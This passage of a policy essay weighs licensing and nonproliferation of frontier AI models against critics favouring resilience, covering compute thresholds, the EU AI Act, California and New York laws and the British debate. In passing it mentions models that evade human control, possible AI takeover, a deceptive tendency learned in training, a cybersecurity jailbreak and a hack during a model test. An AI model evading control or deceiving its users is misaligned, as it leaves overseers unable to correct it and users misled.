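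Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Grok 4 took about five times as much computing as the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has similar general capability, took at most a twentieth of it. If these estimates are right, the rule would have covered Grok 4, a closed model, but exempted DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed lowering the threshold by a formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. They also noticed a loophole in which one developer publishes a model below the threshold and another trains it further until it exceeds the threshold. To address this, they suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models up to one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, or down to 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. A 10^24 cutoff would probably have included DeepSeek-V3.2, along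 with many models that pose no severe risk.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate other models and change the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model (including by simulated attack), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, order a provider to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

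This makes the Commission a supervisory authority with considerable powers, but a provider doesn't need its permission to release a model. A recall order would do little about weights people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover incidents like those of summer 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of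 up to $1 million per violation. It gives officials a good deal of information, including about unreleased models, but no power to refuse a release.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as tier 4 would, but later amendments removed that ban.

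None of these laws requires a licence, and no jurisdiction seems to require one for training a frontier model. China comes closest to requiring a licence for deployment. Under its 2023 interim rules on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this process works much like official approval, but it doesn't cover training.

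A government can also intervene without a licensing system. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #76* that the White House restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly after its release because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. The restrictions ended by 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak. The government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Orders like these can work because both models are closed, so their developers can switch them off.

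### The debate in Britain

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see models before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that any action will follow when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee also found that Britain lacks sufficient controls on internal use, safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment, but it did not list the absence of a licensing scheme as a gap.

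One of the gaps is "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release", which is essentially the proliferation problem. The committee noted that Chinese developers' open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Regulating irreversible release is sensible because a stricter rule for publishing weights would still let developers release models gradually through a service. But companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models, open and closed, so a British rule would bind few of the developers that matter most. The committee therefore wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety as well as domestic law.

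Governments normally have two months to answer such a report, so the formal reply is due in January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, already set out four principles on 30 November: human control, transparency, independent verification of how developers manage risks, and AI for good. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he also said that developers should get models into the hands of good actors and not make them available to bad ones. That is hard to reconcile with publishing weights, since the developer can't choose who downloads them. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation and did not announce a bill.

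Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had earlier refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Even if he is right, neither point applies to models built abroad, which are the committee's main concern.

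On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty to let independent experts test models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported his worry that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 that the rules should apply to any model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based, because companies want to keep their customers.

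It's uncertain whether the British market is large enough for that to work. But Reynolds' worry applies only to closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withhold them from Britain, and British law can't stop attackers elsewhere from getting them.

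## Checking the case for restriction against its critics

Reynolds doubts that one country can pass a frontier AI law alone, and other critics doubt that any government should aim to restrict models. Their objections amount to four questions about any policy based on the proliferation problem: whether it can stop models from spreading, whether it targets the best models or a fixed level of danger, who gains power from it, and whether preparing for the spread would work better.

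Only one of the main critics, Jeremy Howard, wrote about the white paper itself. Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, began *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) as a "red team" review, meant to find the proposal's weaknesses. Two of the white paper's authors gave him early versions, and a third helped him strengthen the critique. The other critics wrote about similar reasoning elsewhere, such as OpenAI's call for licences, so their objections apply to the white paper only where its argument is the same.

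### Can anyone stop the spread?

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in mid-2023 that governments could not enforce a licensing system for long. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, points out that malicious developers can ignore a licence requirement. To catch them, a government might make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, so the reporting would have to cover smaller and smaller customers, until there were too many developers to police. They concluded that licensing would gain governments a few years at most.

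Their figures are now dated. The cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Training it took 384 graphics processors 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly rental prices they cited, $1.44 to $4.10 per processor. Their estimate therefore assumes a price near the bottom of that range. Falcon also wasn't at the frontier. By Howard's account, the best open language models of July 2023 were still worse than GPT-4.

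Costs seem to have fallen faster for language models than for image classifiers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, the cost of a capability would fall from $100 million to $1 million in four years, compared with about eight and a half years at the rate for image classifiers. "A few years" was therefore a reasonable guess for how long high costs alone would keep a capability scarce, but it was too long for a capability that a well-funded rival can match and publish, which now tends to take months.

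Anderljung and colleagues listed this dependence on cost among their uncertainties. Their system relies partly on the assumption that highly capable models will keep needing large resources. If millions of people could afford to build one, they wrote, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses. So far the assumption has held for the very best models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier, where a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator can easily find those companies, but not everyone who copies or imitates their models.

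Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, expects "pirate AI" to escape a licensing system just as pirate radio does. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he describes one illegal station that the FCC shut down, a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Inspectors could find the station by its broadcast signal, which a downloaded model on a private server doesn't emit.

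Events in 2026 have made permanent prevention look even less likely, at least for hacking. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities out of malicious hands. OODA Loop's *Why Blocking AI Models Won't Stop the Cyber Threats They Create* argues that the short-lived American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could only be a temporary solution, because other companies soon catch up. Temporary controls can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare.

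### Is the target the frontier or a fixed capability?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models are at the time. These cost more and more to train, so few organisations can build them. A fixed-capability target is a particular skill, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. It may be extremely expensive when it first appears, but it rapidly becomes cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist only needs a model good enough for the attack, which may be far from the best available at the time.

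Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but she thinks AI is doing so.

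She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which she reads as a plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose controlling advanced chips like enriched uranium, by licensing sellers, recording every resale and inspecting data centres. Developers would have to protect their models' weights from terrorists and disloyal employees. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

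Hendrycks and colleagues differ from the white paper in preferring not to license AI developers. They argue that the best safeguards can change every year and that most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when somebody misuses a model to cause great harm.

Toner's argument is strongest against the chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues support them with a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. This correlation shows that compute matters, but not that a particular capability will always need the same amount. Tracking chips can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand, but nobody can realistically monitor every group of eight chips in a basement. A ban on releasing virologist models is less vulnerable to her argument, because it applies to any model with the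 dangerous skill, however little it cost to train. The ban would still fail once a hostile group could afford to train such a model itself.

The white paper addresses fixed capabilities, but its compute threshold picks out developers near the frontier. Licensing those developers may delay a dangerous capability, but won't keep it scarce for long. Anderljung is also the senior author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al.), which reaches a similar conclusion. It warns that restrictions on an absolute level of capability would affect more and more small developers, and someday perhaps individual citizens. Restrictions based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer.

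Toner still wants governments to build defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first clear sight of a capability and its wide availability. They can lengthen the buffer with a short delay before open release, and she supports limited efforts of this kind. Better forecasting also lengthens it, by making it start sooner. Companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

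An adaptation buffer can therefore be longer than the lag. If testers foresee a capability six months before any model has it, and open-weight developers take four months to catch up, defenders have ten months to prepare.

Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, only want to delay open releases by a year or two. That is close to her own view, so part of the dispute is about how long restrictions should last. She also excludes from her argument the risk that AI systems themselves take over, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than they are. The white paper's severe risks include models that evade human control, and her argument does not address that part of its case.

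### Who gains power?

Howard thinks licensing would give too much power to the companies that hold the licences. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. The only sure way to prevent misuse is to give people a narrow, controlled service instead of the model itself. But the companies that run the service can still study and alter the full model's weights and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they could end up stronger than any state, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the weights.

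This argument depends on AI becoming that powerful. If it doesn't, Howard expects licensing to be unnecessary and perhaps to give industry some undeserved influence, which he says we can live with.

Howard wrote that the white paper fails to address this imbalance of power. The paper does discuss the general problem of concentrated power. Anderljung and colleagues warned that licences could centralise power in the licensed companies, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse their control over AI, and that regulators who depend on industry experts might favour the industry. To counter centralisation, they suggested intervening against abuses of market dominance, subsidising smaller developers' compliance costs, and supporting wide access to low-risk systems. None of these measures gives outsiders full access to the most powerful models, so Howard's specific worry remains unanswered.

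They had more practical suggestions for preventing regulatory capture, such as a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated. They left open which body should hold the new powers and what checks it would need.

Wheeler's experience suggests that capture is a serious risk. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. It originally expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got these duties weakened or removed. The comparison with AI is imperfect because radio frequencies are scarce, so one station's licence shuts out another. A government could give a safety licence to every AI developer that meets the standard, though compliance costs might still keep newcomers out. Wheeler still wants standards for AI and a new agency to enforce them.

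Power can also become concentrated without a licensing law. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the most cyber-capable American models, and that those who draw up the lists can't know who will be attacked next. Relying on a few models also creates security risks. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that if thousands of products use the same model, a single flaw can expose them all.

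Howard would rather give everyone the full models, because he expects most people to use them to create and protect. This argument is most convincing where many defenders can find and fix problems faster than a few attackers can exploit them, and much less so for a contagious pathogen, where one successful attacker could be enough.

He would also regulate the use of models instead of their development. People who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. He claims that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

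Theft is a problem for this claim. The thief does the harm, but the developer has to protect the weights beforehand, possibly while the model is still in training. Howard himself expects people to use bribery and blackmail to get the weights. Internal use is another problem, as the hack of Hugging Face during an OpenAI test shows. Howard could reply that running a test counts as use, but then rules on use would apply inside AI companies before release, and his position would be much closer to the white paper's.

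Rules on use can also be burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs and many services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules would do little about a tendency to deceive that a model learned in training, since its users can seldom detect or correct it. Governments can regulate both the development and the use of AI. A commentary in Lawfare notes that aviation authorities approve new aircraft and also regulate who flies them, how airlines maintain them and where they land.

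Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the models. In their example, the rules apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They prefer this to a compute threshold because small models can be very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Company-wide rules can also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as a disloyal employee or the theft of a research secret.

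A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups, which addresses part of Howard's concern about competition. How much power regulators gain would depend on the duties imposed, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. These could range from simple disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants. The big companies would keep the full models in either case.

Proliferation is the weakness of this proposal. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the biggest developers may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons. They say they have no very good answer for those models. Strict rules on possessing them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They see a much clearer case for making critical infrastructure harder to damage.

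### Is preparation better than restriction?

The Knight Institute at Columbia University published a second essay by the two Princeton researchers in May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

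- It restricts people because of harms that the government expects but that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has. The licences in the white paper would have the first two, but not the third if a legislature passed them in the ordinary way. The White House's restrictions on Fable 5 seem to have had the second and third, although a jailbreak had already shown a specific weakness.

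Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. After worms first spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing patches, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Freely available automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders could often make better use of them than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

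This history is encouraging, but Lee and colleagues showed that the new models can also turn a security fix into an attack before users receive the fix. Defenders therefore have to install patches faster as well as find more flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an easy transition, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended today.

The critics also concede that delay can help. Tests before release could give defenders more time, and restricting access to advanced models might be useful in the short run. They object to making restriction the main defence. If a technical breakthrough suddenly made training much cheaper, the restriction would fail, and the damage would be greater in a society that had not prepared.

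Governments have been slow to prepare. The Knight Institute essay argues that this is because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government handles badly. A president can more easily give orders to a few AI companies. This explanation somewhat weakens the essay's case, because advice to rely on resilience is of little use to a government that can't organise it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, since AI won't be the last technology that people can misuse.

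Supporters of frontier regulation have also argued for preparation. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues welcomed efforts to make society less vulnerable but didn't discuss them in detail. A year later, Bernardi and colleagues did discuss them in detail, and presented adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models. They compare it with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

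Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when it acts. For a power grid, avoidance makes an attack less likely, for example through cooperation between countries to catch cyberterrorists. Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and patch weaknesses first. Remedy reduces the damage after a successful attack, for example with backup power for hospitals. They also recommend releasing models in stages, which gives society more time to adapt, so restriction and preparation can support each other.

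Society may adapt to AI's dangers too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Toner is similarly pessimistic about how society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and in cybersecurity that time seems to be getting shorter.

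Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its outdated software, but attackers will have a new hacking capability four months after it first appears. The hospital needs eight more months, which could come from restrictions that delay the spread, forecasts that predict the capability before it first appears, or both. If these can't provide enough time, the hospital should spend the four months on backups and paper procedures so that it can keep treating patients during an attack.
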